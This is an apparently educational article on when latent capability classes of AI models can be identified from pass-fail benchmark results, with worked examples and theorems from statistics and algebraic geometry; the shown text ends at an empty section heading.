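# Inferring hidden capability classes from pass-fail benchmark items: what latent class identifiability requires

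## The latent class model and what it means to identify it

A latent class model is a statistical model for data in which many respondents answer the same questions and each respondent belongs to one of a few unobserved groups. Researchers in psychology, education and medicine have used such models since the 1960s, for example to group examinees by what they have learned or patients by the disease behind their test results. AI benchmarks produce similar data, since each AI model attempts each item (one question or task) and a scorer records a pass or a fail. An evaluator may hope to infer capability classes from these results, such as one class of models that can carry out multi-step deductions and another that cannot. Identifiability concerns whether the data could ever support that inference. If two different accounts of the classes would produce exactly the same data, no amount of testing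 can distinguish them.

### From a table of passes and fails to classes

Take six AI models and four items, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each row of zeros and ones is a response pattern. In general the table has N rows, one per tested model, and J columns, one per item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, lists real tables of this kind. One holds the results of 134 coding agents on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, and another holds the results of 14 web-browsing agents on the 812 tasks of WebArena.

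Models A and D have the same total but passed none of the same items. Real models can also have similar totals while differing in which items they pass. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, compared two 70-billion-parameter language models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on 5,761 items from the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Their totals differed by seven items, but OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in order and Smaug was better at logical deductions about three objects. Such differences can also reflect a preference for certain answer letters rather than skill. Two variants of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, scored within four items of each other on a 250-item task about humorous misspellings of names, but one led by about 30 percentage points where the correct option was A, and the other by about 35 where it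 was C. Identifiability concerns whether classes can be recovered, not what they mean, so a class that an analyst finds in such a table could consist of models that favor a certain letter.

The obvious guess is that the six rows above come from two kinds of model, one good at items 1 and 2 and the other good at items 3 and 4. Three kinds would also fit the rows, with C and F forming the third. Comparing these guesses requires a definition of "kind".

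*Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) sets out the standard definition, which has three parts. Each tested model belongs to exactly one of r latent classes. The class proportion $\pi_c$ is the share of the tested population in class c, and the proportions sum to 1. The pass probability $p_{cj}$ is the chance that a member of class c passes item j. It is the same for all members of a class but may differ between items.

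To these the model adds an assumption, conditional independence: within a class, passing one item says nothing about passing another. The probability of a whole response pattern $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_J)$ is then

$$P(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{r} \pi_c \prod_{j=1}^{J} p_{cj}^{\,x_j}\,(1-p_{cj})^{1-x_j}.$$

The product is the chance that a member of class c produces the pattern. It multiplies the pass probabilities of the items passed and the fail probabilities of the items failed. The sum averages this chance over the classes, weighting each by its share. Statisticians call this weighted average a mixture.

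Suppose, for the table above, that half the population belongs to a class with pass probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 on the four items, and the other half to a class with 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. A member of the first class produces model A's pattern, 1100, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.5184, and a member of the second class produces it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0004. The pattern therefore has probability 0.2594 in the whole population.

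Conditionally independent items can still be associated across the population. In this example, 55% of models pass item 1 and 55% pass item 2, so if the items were unrelated, about 30% would pass both. In fact 42.5% do, because a model that passes item 1 probably belongs to the class that is also good at item 2. In a latent class model, such associations arise only from differences between classes, and an analyst has to recover the classes from these associations.

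The formula leaves the classes unrestricted, so any class may have any pass probability on any item. In a mastery-profile model, each class specifies which of K skills a tested model has, which makes 2^K classes. A table called the Q-matrix ties the pass probabilities to the skills that each item requires. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) fitted such a model to language models in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*. A continuous-ability model has no classes, and places every tested model on a scale along which the chance of a pass rises smoothly.

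### Two accounts of one item

The smallest case in which identification fails has one item and two classes of equal size. Gordon, Jahn and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions*, use it to show why a single observation per respondent cannot be enough. On one account of the classes, members of the stronger class pass the item with probability 3/4 and members of the weaker class with probability 1/4. On a rival account, the stronger class always passes and the weaker class never does. The share of models that pass is

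- on the 3/4 and 1/4 account, ½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½;
- on the 1 and 0 account, ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

With one item, the only response patterns are a pass and a fail, so the data can determine only the pass rate, which here is ½. Testing a million models would give that rate to three decimal places but no reason to prefer either account. The difference matters if the item is a dangerous task, because on the first account every model can sometimes do it, and on the second half of them never can.

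There are other candidates besides these two. Any pair of pass probabilities at equal distances above and below ½ gives the same result, including ½ and ½, where the classes no longer differ. If the class sizes can also vary, there are still more candidates. For example, four fifths of the models could pass with probability 5/8 while the rest always fail.

A further observation of the same respondent helps. Suppose every model attempts the item twice, independently. On the 3/4 and 1/4 account, three models in eight will pass once and fail once. On the 1 and 0 account none will, so a single mixed result refutes it. But other accounts still fit. If one fifth of the models always pass and four fifths pass with probability 3/8, then 5/16 of the models pass twice, 3/8 pass once and 5/16 never pass, exactly as on the 3/4 and 1/4 account. An analyst who already knew that the classes were equal in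 size could dismiss this rival, but without that knowledge two attempts are not enough.

### Strict, generic and local identifiability

The parameters of the latent class model are the class proportions and pass probabilities. The formula turns any choice of parameters into a distribution of response patterns. The model is identifiable if we could recover the parameters from that distribution when we know it exactly, as if infinitely many models had taken the test.

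The response probabilities can never determine how the classes are numbered. Renumbering the classes changes no probability, and r classes can be numbered in r! ways, so two classes allow 2 numberings and four allow 24. This is called label swapping. Because it changes only the names of the classes, statisticians ignore it when they judge identifiability, and call a model identifiable "up to label swapping". It can still be a nuisance in practice, because two runs of the same software may return the same classes in a different order. Allman and colleagues also warn that it can cause major problems in Bayesian analyses.

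Strict identifiability, the most demanding property, holds if every admissible set of parameters gives a different distribution of response patterns, up to label swapping. Gyllenberg and colleagues proved in 1994 that unrestricted latent class models with pass-fail items are not strictly identifiable. For example, if two classes have identical pass probabilities on every item, only their combined size affects the data, so proportions of 0.3 and 0.3 give the same distribution as 0.5 and 0.1. Adding items does not remove this exception, because the two classes may have identical pass probabilities on the new items as well.

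Biologists had meanwhile been using these models to identify bacteria, apparently without problems. Allman and colleagues explain why with a weaker notion, generic identifiability, which requires the same uniqueness except on a set of parameter values that has zero volume. A line drawn on a square is such a set because it has no area, and a point chosen at random in the square will almost surely miss it. The parameter values that give two classes exactly equal pass probabilities form another such set. Allman and colleagues argue that an analyst using a generically identifiable model is unlikely to encounter the exceptions, so generic identifiability is generally sufficient for data analysis.

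That argument is persuasive only if nothing pushes the true parameters toward the exceptional set. Gu (2022), in *Blessing of Dependence*, points out that the exceptions can lie well inside the parameter space and have a plain statistical meaning. She studies models with several yes-or-no traits, each measured by its own items. When every trait has exactly two items, the parameters are identifiable if and only if the traits are statistically dependent on one another. A test designer who picks skills because they are unrelated would make the exception more likely. Generic identifiability is a good standard for a benchmark, but it is important to know which cases it excludes.

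A set of parameters is locally identifiable if no other set close to it gives the same pattern probabilities, even if a distant set does. The usual test goes back to the statistician Leo Goodman in 1974, and Ouyang and Xu (2021) restate it in *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates*. It involves taking the derivative of every pattern's probability with respect to every parameter and checking that no small joint change of the parameters leaves all the probabilities the same. The one-item example fails this test because raising the 3/4 to 0.76 and lowering the 1/4 to 0.24 leaves the share of passes at one half. Such a failure is severe because, as Gu notes, infinitely many alternatives then lie arbitrarily close to the true values, and any conclusion about the parameters is invalid.

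Work on identifiability usually assumes that the number of classes, r, is known. Allman and colleagues make this assumption throughout and do not address how to find r. Proving that three classes can be recovered if there are three is therefore not evidence that there are three.

### Identifying, estimating and assigning

A claim such as "this model belongs to the class that cannot do the task" depends on three separate questions: whether perfect data would uniquely determine the classes, whether the N models tested are enough to estimate them, and whether this particular model can be assigned to one of them.

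Identification depends on the items and on the assumptions about the classes, not on N. A good fit is easy to mistake for identification. Gordon and colleagues distinguish learning a mixture, which means finding some parameters that reproduce the statistics of the data, from identifying it, which means finding parameters close to the true ones. In the one-item example, both accounts reproduce the data perfectly, so finding either one counts as learning the mixture. An evaluator who reports only that a two-class model fits the benchmark well has not shown that those classes are the right ones.

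Even when the classes are identifiable, a finite sample limits how precisely the pass probabilities can be estimated. Suppose the class of every tested model is known. With 14 models, as in the WebArena table, and two equal classes, each pass probability is estimated from about seven models. If its true value is 0.9, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.11. With 134 models, the standard error is about 0.04. These are best cases, because in practice the analyst must infer the classes from the same passes and fails.

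Assigning a model to a class can fail even when every parameter is known exactly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model with pattern x belongs to class c is that class's term in the sum for P(x), divided by the whole sum. In the four-item example, a model with the pattern 1100 belongs to the first class with probability 0.5184/0.5188, or 99.9%. The pattern 1010 has probability 0.0144 under either class, so the odds are even and the result gives no information about the model's class. Nearly one model in ten from that population would produce a pattern with even odds. The evaluator would need more evidence about that particular model, since testing other models could only improve parameter estimates that are already exact.

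The answers also depend on one another. In the single-item example, a model that passes belongs to the stronger class with probability 3/4 if the two classes' pass probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, and with certainty if they are 1 and 0. The data cannot distinguish these two cases, so they cannot determine how confident the assignment should be. Software will still report a probability, calculated from whichever parameter values its fitting procedure reached.

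### Who the respondents are

In an educational test, the respondents are people, and N is the number of people who took it. For AI, researchers must decide what counts as a respondent. Stanford AIMS Lab uses the language model alone for knowledge tests, but for agent tests it uses the combination of a model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and a strategy for using them. Classes found in agent test data are therefore classes of combinations, and two entries with the same model may fall into different classes because of their scaffolds.

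Whatever the choice, respondents are scarce. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, a public collection of item-level results, covers 8.4 million items from 270 benchmarks but only 781 AI systems. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), which analyzes coding agents, repeats a warning by Jiang and colleagues that human testing is usually the reverse, with many test takers and few items.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026) observe in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries to one fixed model may reduce noise without creating additional independent respondents. Under the latent class formula, one model belongs to one class, so all its attempts come from that class, and even a thousand of them carry no information about how large the class is or how members of the other classes would do. An analyst who enters eight attempts by one model as eight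 rows therefore reports a sample size of eight when it is actually one.

Repeated attempts are still useful for estimating one model's pass probability on one task, provided that the attempts are independent and that the task and the model's configuration stay the same. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one of its two settings, Google's Gemini never fully passed 6 of the tasks and passed the other 19 between one and seven times. With only one attempt per task, those 19 would have been a mix of passes and fails, indistinguishable from tasks that the model always passes or always fails. Repeated attempts make the model's row of the table more precise and can help to place the model in a class.

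Takayama and Shimizu note that the tested language models are not a random sample and that related models may violate the assumption of independent respondents. Forty fine-tuned copies of one base model on a leaderboard amount to far fewer than forty independent respondents. A class proportion estimated from a leaderboard is a share of the models on that leaderboard, so it depends on which models people chose to submit.

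A developer with a single new model cannot estimate classes from that model alone. Running it once on 5,000 items yields 5,000 passes and fails, but together they form one response pattern, which is a single draw from the mixture. The developer can at most assign the model to one of the classes already estimated from other models. This assumes that the model belongs to one of those classes, but it may be the first member of a new one.

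## How many different items are enough in principle

A single item cannot identify two classes, even with a second attempt. Different items provide more information because each pair and triple of items has its own association across the tested population. For unrestricted classes, two items are still too few, but three are enough to identify two classes. The required number of items then grows so slowly with the number of classes that a benchmark with hundreds of items has far more than it needs.

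### Solving for two classes by hand

Suppose 30% of models belong to a stronger class that passes each of three items with probability 0.8, and 70% to a weaker class that passes each with probability 0.2. The task is to recover these four numbers from the probabilities of the response patterns.

The pass rate of each item is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The covariance of two items is the share of models that pass both, minus the share that would pass both if the items were independent. Here the share that pass both is 0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.22, so the covariance is 0.22 − 0.38² = 0.0756. The third central moment extends this idea to three items. Each item's pass rate is subtracted from a model's score of 1 or 0 on that item, and the product of the three differences is averaged over all models. The result is 0.018144.

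Write $\pi$ for the proportion of the first class and $d_j$ for its pass probability on item j minus that of the second class. Conditional independence then gives the covariance $\sigma_{ij}$ of items i and j, and the third central moment $\tau$, as

$$\sigma_{ij} = \pi(1-\pi)\,d_i d_j, \qquad \tau = \pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\,d_1 d_2 d_3.$$

Squaring $\tau$ and dividing by the product of the three covariances removes the differences $d_j$ and leaves an equation for the class proportion alone:

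$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma_{12}\,\sigma_{13}\,\sigma_{23}} = \frac{(1-2\pi)^2}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

In the example the left side is 0.018144²/0.0756³ = 0.762. Since $(1-2\pi)^2 = 1 - 4\pi(1-\pi)$, it follows that $\pi(1-\pi)$ = 1/4.762 = 0.21, so $\pi$ is 0.3 or 0.7. Then $d_1^2 = \sigma_{12}\sigma_{13}/(\sigma_{23}\,\pi(1-\pi))$ = 0.0756/0.21 = 0.36, so the classes differ by 0.6 on item 1, and the same argument gives 0.6 for the other two items. Because $\tau$ is positive, the first class is the stronger one if $\pi$ is 0.3 and the weaker one if $\pi$ is 0.7, which is the same solution with the classes renumbered. The pass probabilities are 0.38 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.8 and 0.38 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.2, as they should be. *Tree cumulants and the geometry of binary tree models* (2010) gives general formulas like these for all seven parameters of the model (one class proportion and six pass probabilities).

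Two items would not have been enough. Two classes of equal size with pass probabilities of about 0.655 and 0.105 also have pass rates of 0.38 and covariances of 0.0756, so an analyst who looks at only one or two items at a time cannot distinguish this account from the true one. With three items the accounts differ, because the third central moment is zero when the classes are equal in size. On the true account 15.9% of models pass all three items, and on the rival 14.1% do. Making the two items more informative, for example by scoring them in many grades, would not help. Allman and colleagues cite Joseph Kruskal's remark that a table of two variables never determines two or more classes uniquely.

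The calculation divides by covariances, so it fails if the two classes pass some item at the same rate. If $d_3$ is zero, both covariances of item 3 and the third central moment are zero, which leaves only the covariance of items 1 and 2 to determine $\pi$, $d_1$ and $d_2$. *Implicit inequality constraints in a binary tree model* (2009) includes this degenerate case in a full description of the distributions that two classes can produce on three items. Under that description, the product of the three covariances cannot be negative, because it equals $(\pi(1-\pi))^3(d_1d_2d_3)^2$. So if models that pass item 1 tend to pass items 2 and 3, but models that pass item 2 tend to fail item 3, two classes cannot explain the results.

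### Counting parameters

A model with r classes and J items has r − 1 free class proportions, since the last one follows from the others, and rJ pass probabilities. That makes r(J + 1) − 1 parameters. There are $2^J$ response patterns, whose probabilities sum to 1, so the data provide $2^J - 1$ free numbers. If there are more parameters than free numbers, infinitely many parameter sets will usually fit. Generic identifiability therefore requires

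$$r(J+1) \le 2^J.$$

For two classes on three items, both sides equal 8, which is consistent with the seven unknowns and seven probabilities in the worked case. The same count limits the number of classes on $J$ items to $2^J/(J+1)$, which allows 3 classes on four items, 5 on five and 93 on ten.

A latent class model can have fewer parameters than free probabilities and still not be identifiable. Leo Goodman described a model with three classes and four pass-fail items, which has 14 parameters and 15 free probabilities. Allman and colleagues explain that the distributions this model can produce fill only 13 dimensions. Almost every one of these distributions therefore comes from infinitely many parameter sets, which form a curve.

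A numerical case is easiest to construct with four items of equal difficulty. Consider two accounts of the same population:

- on the first, 1/16 of the models never pass, 10/16 pass each item with probability 0.4, and 5/16 pass each with probability 0.8;
- on the second, 5/16 of the models pass each item with probability 0.2, 10/16 pass each with probability 0.6, and 1/16 always pass.

The two accounts give each of the sixteen response patterns the same probability. Under both, for example, 14.4% of models pass all four items and 14.4% fail all four. Yet an evaluator who found the first account would report a small class of models that lack the ability altogether, while one who found the second would report a small class that has mastered it. Infinitely many other accounts also fit. With equal items there are five unknowns (three pass probabilities and two proportions), but the data provide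 only four independent values, because the shares of models with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 passes must sum to 1. Goodman's result also covers almost all choices of unequal items.

The dimension is missing because the pattern probabilities must satisfy two conditions, whereas the parameter count allowed for only one. The sixteen probabilities can be arranged in a 4 × 4 table, with the results on items 1 and 2 as rows and the results on items 3 and 4 as columns. Within a class the two pairs of items are independent, so each class contributes a table that is a column multiplied by a row. A sum of three such tables always has a determinant of zero. Pairing item 1 with item 3 instead produces a different 4 × 4 table, whose determinant must also be zero. These two conditions on 15 free probabilities leave at most 13 dimensions.

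Catalisano, Geramita and Gimigliano (2008), in *Secant Varieties of P^1 × ... × P^1 (n-times) Are Not Defective*, proved that Goodman's is the only case of this kind for pass-fail items. For every other combination of r and J, the model has the dimension that the count predicts. Where the count holds, a typical distribution therefore has only finitely many solutions. There can still be more than one, even after discounting label swapping, and an analyst then cannot tell from the distribution which is correct.

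### Kruskal's theorem and merged items

In the 1970s Kruskal proved a theorem that gives a condition for a single solution with three observed variables, each with two or more outcomes. The condition uses a table for each variable, with one row per class containing the probabilities of the outcomes within that class. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The ordinary rank is the size of the largest independent set of rows. Suppose three classes have the rows (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The ordinary rank is 2 because the first two rows are independent, but the Kruskal rank is 1 because the first and third rows are equal. The stricter definition is useful here because this variable cannot help distinguish the first class from the third.

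Call the Kruskal ranks of the three tables $I_1$, $I_2$ and $I_3$. If every class proportion is positive and

$$I_1 + I_2 + I_3 \ge 2r + 2,$$

then the parameters are unique up to label swapping. In the two-class example, each item's table has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Neither is a multiple of the other, so each Kruskal rank is 2, and the condition holds with 6 on both sides. The theorem applies to the actual parameter values, so it gives a definite answer for any particular set of classes that an analyst has in mind.

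A pass-fail item has only two outcomes, so its Kruskal rank is at most 2. The ranks of three such items sum to at most 6, which is enough for only two classes. To identify more classes, Allman and colleagues divide the J items into three groups and treat each group as one composite variable. A composite of two items has four outcomes (00, 01, 10 and 11), and one of k items has $2^k$. Because the groups have no items in common, the composites are independent within each class, as the theorem requires.

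If the pass probabilities are in no special relation to one another, the Kruskal rank of a composite is the number of classes or the number of its outcomes, whichever is smaller. The condition then becomes an exercise in arithmetic:

- For four classes and five items, take two pairs and a single item. The ranks are 4, 4 and 2, and their sum is 10. Since 2r + 2 is also 10, the condition holds.
- For three classes and four items, the only possible grouping is one pair and two single items. The ranks are 3, 2 and 2, and their sum of 7 falls short of the 8 required.

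Failing to meet Kruskal's condition would not by itself prove that identification fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the second case, Goodman's example shows that identification does fail. Adding a fifth item restores it, since the ranks are then 3, 3 and 2, which satisfies the condition. A fifth item of the same difficulty would also distinguish the two rival accounts above, but only by a small margin, with 10.88% of models passing all five items on the first account and 11.12% on the second.

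The general rule follows from the same grouping. Let k be $\log_2 r$ rounded up, so that k items have at least r outcomes between them. Two groups of k items then contribute r each, and one further item contributes 2, which makes exactly 2r + 2. The classes are therefore generically identifiable whenever

$$J \ge 2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1.$$

The argument so far has not shown that the rows of a composite's table can be independent when its entries are products of item probabilities. One example shows that they can. Suppose four classes have pass probabilities of 0 or 1 on two items, so that they always produce 00, 01, 10 and 11 respectively. Each row of the composite's table then has a single 1, in a different column from the others, so the rows are independent. In general, the rows are dependent only where a polynomial in the pass probabilities equals zero. The example shows that this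 polynomial is not zero everywhere, so it can be zero only on a set with zero volume.

The rule still holds when the analyst fixes the class proportions in advance, for example by assuming that all classes are the same size. This case needs a separate proof, which Allman and colleagues give, because parameter sets with equal proportions have zero volume among all parameter sets. A result that holds "except on a set of zero volume" could therefore fail for all of them.

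Elmore, Hall and Neeman showed earlier that some number of items is always enough, but their bound grew in proportion to r log r. Under the newer rule, doubling the number of classes requires only two more items. The parameter count implies that the number of added items cannot fall much below one per doubling, so logarithmic growth is the best possible and only the factor of two could be improved.

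### Closing the gap to the parameter count

That improvement came from algebraic geometry. Geometers treat the pattern probabilities as a tensor, an array with one dimension per item, and the number of classes as the tensor's rank. The distributions that a single class can produce form a curved surface, and an r-class distribution is a weighted average of r points on that surface. The classes are identifiable if no other set of r points on the surface can have the same weighted average.

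Building on the dimension theorem of Catalisano and colleagues, Bocci and Chiantini (2011) proved in *On the identifiability of binary Segre products* that for J > 5 items, r classes are generically identifiable if $r \le 2^{J-1}/J$. This bound is the parameter count for J − 1 items, so one item more than the smallest number that satisfies the parameter count is enough.

Two years later, Bocci, Chiantini and Ottaviani (2013), in *Refined methods for the identifiability of tensors*, used a test based on tangents. It starts from r points on the surface and takes the smallest flat space that is tangent to the surface at all of them. If that space is tangent to the surface nowhere else, the solution is generically unique for that r and J, so one successful choice of points is enough. They ran the test by computer for 6 to 12 items and confirmed uniqueness for every r below $2^J/(J+1)$. For larger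 J they argued by induction, since each extra item doubles the number of classes that the test can handle. The induction reaches 4095/4096 of the limit set by the parameter count.

The remaining shortfall is a small fraction of the limit, but the limit grows exponentially, so the number of uncovered cases grows with it. Ballico, Bernardi and Chiantini (2017), in *On the dimension of contact loci and the identifiability of tensors*, reduced the shortfall to roughly J classes. Casarotti and Mella (2019), in *From non defectivity to identifiability*, reduced it to one. They had noticed that in all known examples where r classes have more than one solution, r + 1 classes have infinitely many. Catalisano and colleagues had already excluded infinite families of solutions for five or more items within the count, so Casarotti and Mella mainly needed to prove that the pattern always holds for large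 enough r. Their theorem covers every r up to $\lfloor 2^J/(J+1)\rfloor - 1$ for five or more items.

The next table shows the largest number of classes for which each result establishes generic identifiability.

| Result | 10 items | 30 items |
|---|---|---|
| Allman and colleagues | 16 | 16,384 |
| Bocci and Chiantini | 51 | 17,895,697 |
| Bocci and colleagues | 93 | 34,628,376 |
| Ballico and colleagues | 84 | 34,636,804 |
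| Casarotti and Mella | 92 | 34,636,832 |
| Limit from the parameter count | 93 | 34,636,833 |

For ten items, the 2013 computer test had already reached the limit, so the later general theorems give slightly lower figures there. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2014, *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors*) extended such checks to all tensors with fewer than 15,000 entries, enough to cover up to 13 pass-fail items. They found uniqueness up to one below the rank of a typical tensor, apart from a short list of known exceptions.

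These proofs use complex numbers, whereas probabilities are real numbers between 0 and 1. A positive result still holds for probabilities, because an equation with only one complex solution cannot have two real ones. *Semialgebraic Geometry of Nonnegative Tensor Rank* (2016) makes this argument for three-variable tables with real or nonnegative entries. A negative result may not hold for probabilities, and this affects one of the exceptions.

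The first exception is Goodman's three classes on four items, and the second is five classes on five items. Five classes on five items have 29 parameters, fewer than the 31 free probabilities, but Bocci and Chiantini proved that a typical distribution of this kind has exactly two solutions. The second solution would mislead an analyst only if it also consisted of valid probabilities. *Real identifiability vs complex identifiability* (2016) finds regions of nonzero volume where tensors have several complex solutions but only one real one. So five items may identify five classes for some parameter values and not for others. An evaluator has little reason to work out which values, because a sixth item makes the solution generically unique.

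Difficulties also arise when the number of parameters equals the number of independent response-pattern probabilities. This happens for two classes on three items, where the solution is unique, and next for 16 classes on seven items. Hauenstein, Oeding and colleagues (2015), in *Homotopy techniques for tensor decomposition and perfect identifiability*, studied such cases numerically. They start from a known solution, change the tensor gradually until it returns to its original value, and track the solution throughout. If they end with a different solution, the tensor has at least two. A numerical check for seven items showed that 16 classes are not identifiable, so 16 classes need eight items.

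According to the same work, a benchmark designer could make more classes identifiable by adding one grade to one item. With four pass-fail items, at most two classes are generically identifiable. If one of the four items instead has three grades, such as fail, partial credit and pass, a typical distribution determines four classes uniquely.

Repeating items also adds information, though less than adding new items does. In *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties*, Massarenti and Mella (2022) study tensors that correspond to a test in which every model attempts each item several times, independently and with the same pass probability each time. With three items and two attempts at each, up to five classes are generically identifiable, and with six classes there are exactly two solutions. With one attempt per item, three items identify two classes and six different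 items identify nine.

Combining these results gives the number of items for each number of classes:

| Classes (r) | Items needed to pass the parameter count | Items sufficient by $2\lceil \log_2 r\rceil + 1$ | Items sufficient by the later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 16 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| $2^{28}$ | 34 | 57 | 34 |

The last row covers the 28 mathematical skills that Liu and colleagues derived for MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. The skills include the triangle inequality, conic sections and complex numbers. Twenty-eight skills give $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, mastery profiles.

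### What the count means for a real benchmark

Hardly any benchmark has too few items by this standard. The 25 tasks of *Bank-World* are enough for 4,096 unrestricted classes under the rule of Allman and colleagues, and for over a million under the later results. For the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, even the older rule allows $2^{249}$ classes, a number with 75 digits. Nobody proposes to sort AI systems into nearly that many groups. Almost every benchmark will pass a check of whether it has enough items, so passing should not reassure an evaluator much.

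The number of items matters more when an evaluator splits a benchmark into topics and looks for classes within each. A topic with four items supports at most two classes, and one with five items supports at most four, however many items the whole benchmark has. The same limits apply to short tests of a single dangerous capability, where each task may be expensive to build and run.

Even when there are enough items, the theorem assumes that the analyst knows the exact probability of every response pattern. With 34 items and $2^{28}$ classes, there are about 17 billion patterns, and the unrestricted model has about 9.4 billion parameters. The theorem doesn't cover how many models an evaluator would have to test to estimate these probabilities closely, and that requirement is much harder to meet than the one on items.

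The guarantee also depends on knowing r. Without a limit on the number of classes, no number of items is enough, because a model with one class per response pattern can fit any set of pattern probabilities perfectly. Each class produces its own pattern with certainty, and its proportion equals that pattern's probability. This model needs up to $2^J$ classes, and the theorem excludes it only because the analyst has already assumed that there are fewer.

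Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, consider models with one or more continuous abilities instead of classes. The chance of a pass depends on these abilities through a known curve, and the abilities may have a distribution of any shape. Cui and Xu prove that exact identifiability then fails for almost all parameter values, because an analyst can change the item parameters slightly and adjust the ability distribution so that every response pattern keeps its probability. Fixing the mean, the variance and any finite number of further moments of the distribution does not prevent this. Under suitable conditions, however, the range of item parameters that fit the same data shrinks faster than any power of 1/J as the number of items, J, grows. For long benchmarks, Cui and Xu therefore regard the failure as a much smaller obstacle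 to estimation than researchers commonly expect.

With a known number of classes, the main remaining assumption is that the true parameters lie outside the exceptional set of zero volume. This assumption can fail if the classes pass an item at the same rate, as with $d_3 = 0$ in the three-item case, or if some items are near copies of one another. The analyst's choice of model can also put the parameters in the exceptional set. In a skill-profile model, the Q-matrix makes many classes share the same pass probability on an item, and parameters with such ties have zero volume in the unrestricted parameter space. The figures of 34 and 57 items for $2^{28}$ classes therefore don't establish identifiability for a model with 28 skills, which needs conditions on the Q-matrix itself.

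## When items repeat or fail to separate the classes

The rule of $2\lceil \log_2 r\rceil + 1$ items holds for almost every set of parameters, but the exceptions resemble what happens in real benchmarks. Every class may pass an easy item or fail a hard one. Test writers also produce many items from one template by changing the names and numbers, and these items may all have the same pass probabilities. The rule does not guarantee identification when such ties occur. A designer who expects ties needs a condition that guarantees identification for every set of parameters that meets it.

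Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali (2018) prove a theorem of this kind in *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures*. Population genetics partly motivated their work. In that field, many observed variables have the same distribution in every subpopulation, and only a small fraction help distinguish the subpopulations.

### Counting separated items

An item is separated if its pass probability differs between every pair of classes. With three classes, an item with pass probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 is separated. An item with 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 is not, because it cannot distinguish the two stronger classes. The theorem says that if every class proportion is positive and at least

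$$2r - 1$$

items are separated, then no other parameters with r or fewer classes give the same distribution of response patterns. Two classes need three separated items, three need five and ten need nineteen. The remaining items may have any pass probabilities, including ties, and the distribution determines those probabilities too.

With 2r − 2 or fewer separated items, some mixtures of r classes have an alternative that fits equally well, though many do not. Five items identify almost every set of four classes, but the theorem requires seven to guarantee identification without exceptions.

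Gordon and colleagues derive the result from Kruskal's theorem. They put r − 1 separated items in each of two groups and a single item in a third. The single item has Kruskal rank 2, so Kruskal's condition holds if each of the first two groups has rank r, which requires the classes' distributions over that group's response patterns to be linearly independent.

A small case shows why r − 1 items are enough. Let three classes have pass probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on each of two items, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be a model's scores of 1 or 0. The product $(X_1 - 0.2)(X_2 - 0.5)$ averages zero in the first class because its first factor does, and zero in the second class because its second factor does. In the third class it averages 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Any weighted sum of the first two classes' distributions would also give an average of zero, so the third class's distribution cannot be such a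 sum. The same argument works for any of r classes, using one item for each of the r − 1 others. The items must separate the classes because a factor that averages zero in one of the other classes must not also average zero in the class of interest.

Tahmasebi and colleagues use the same cancellation in a different form. They define the characteristic polynomial

$$C(x_1,\ldots,x_J) = \sum_{c=1}^{r} \pi_c \prod_{j=1}^{J} (x_j - p_{cj}).$$

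The response patterns determine this polynomial because its coefficients are, up to sign, the shares of models that pass each set of items. Two accounts of the classes therefore fit the same data if and only if they have the same polynomial. Setting $x_j$ equal to $p_{cj}$ on a separated item removes only class c. The proof removes one class from the true account and one from the rival, then applies the theorem for r − 1 classes to what is left. These removals use up at most two separated items, so each additional class requires two more items.

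For graded items, such as those with partial credit, Tahmasebi and colleagues show that 2r items are enough, only one more than for pass-fail items, if each item has some grade whose probability differs between every pair of classes.

An analyst can count separated items only after estimating the pass probabilities. If the fitted classes have 2r − 1 separated items, no other set of r classes produces exactly the same pattern probabilities. But estimates hardly ever tie exactly, so the analyst should count an item as separated only if every two classes' estimates differ by more than the estimation error. With r classes, the two closest pass probabilities on any item differ by at most 1/(r − 1), and the smaller the difference, the more models an evaluator has to test.

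### Six items that cannot identify four classes

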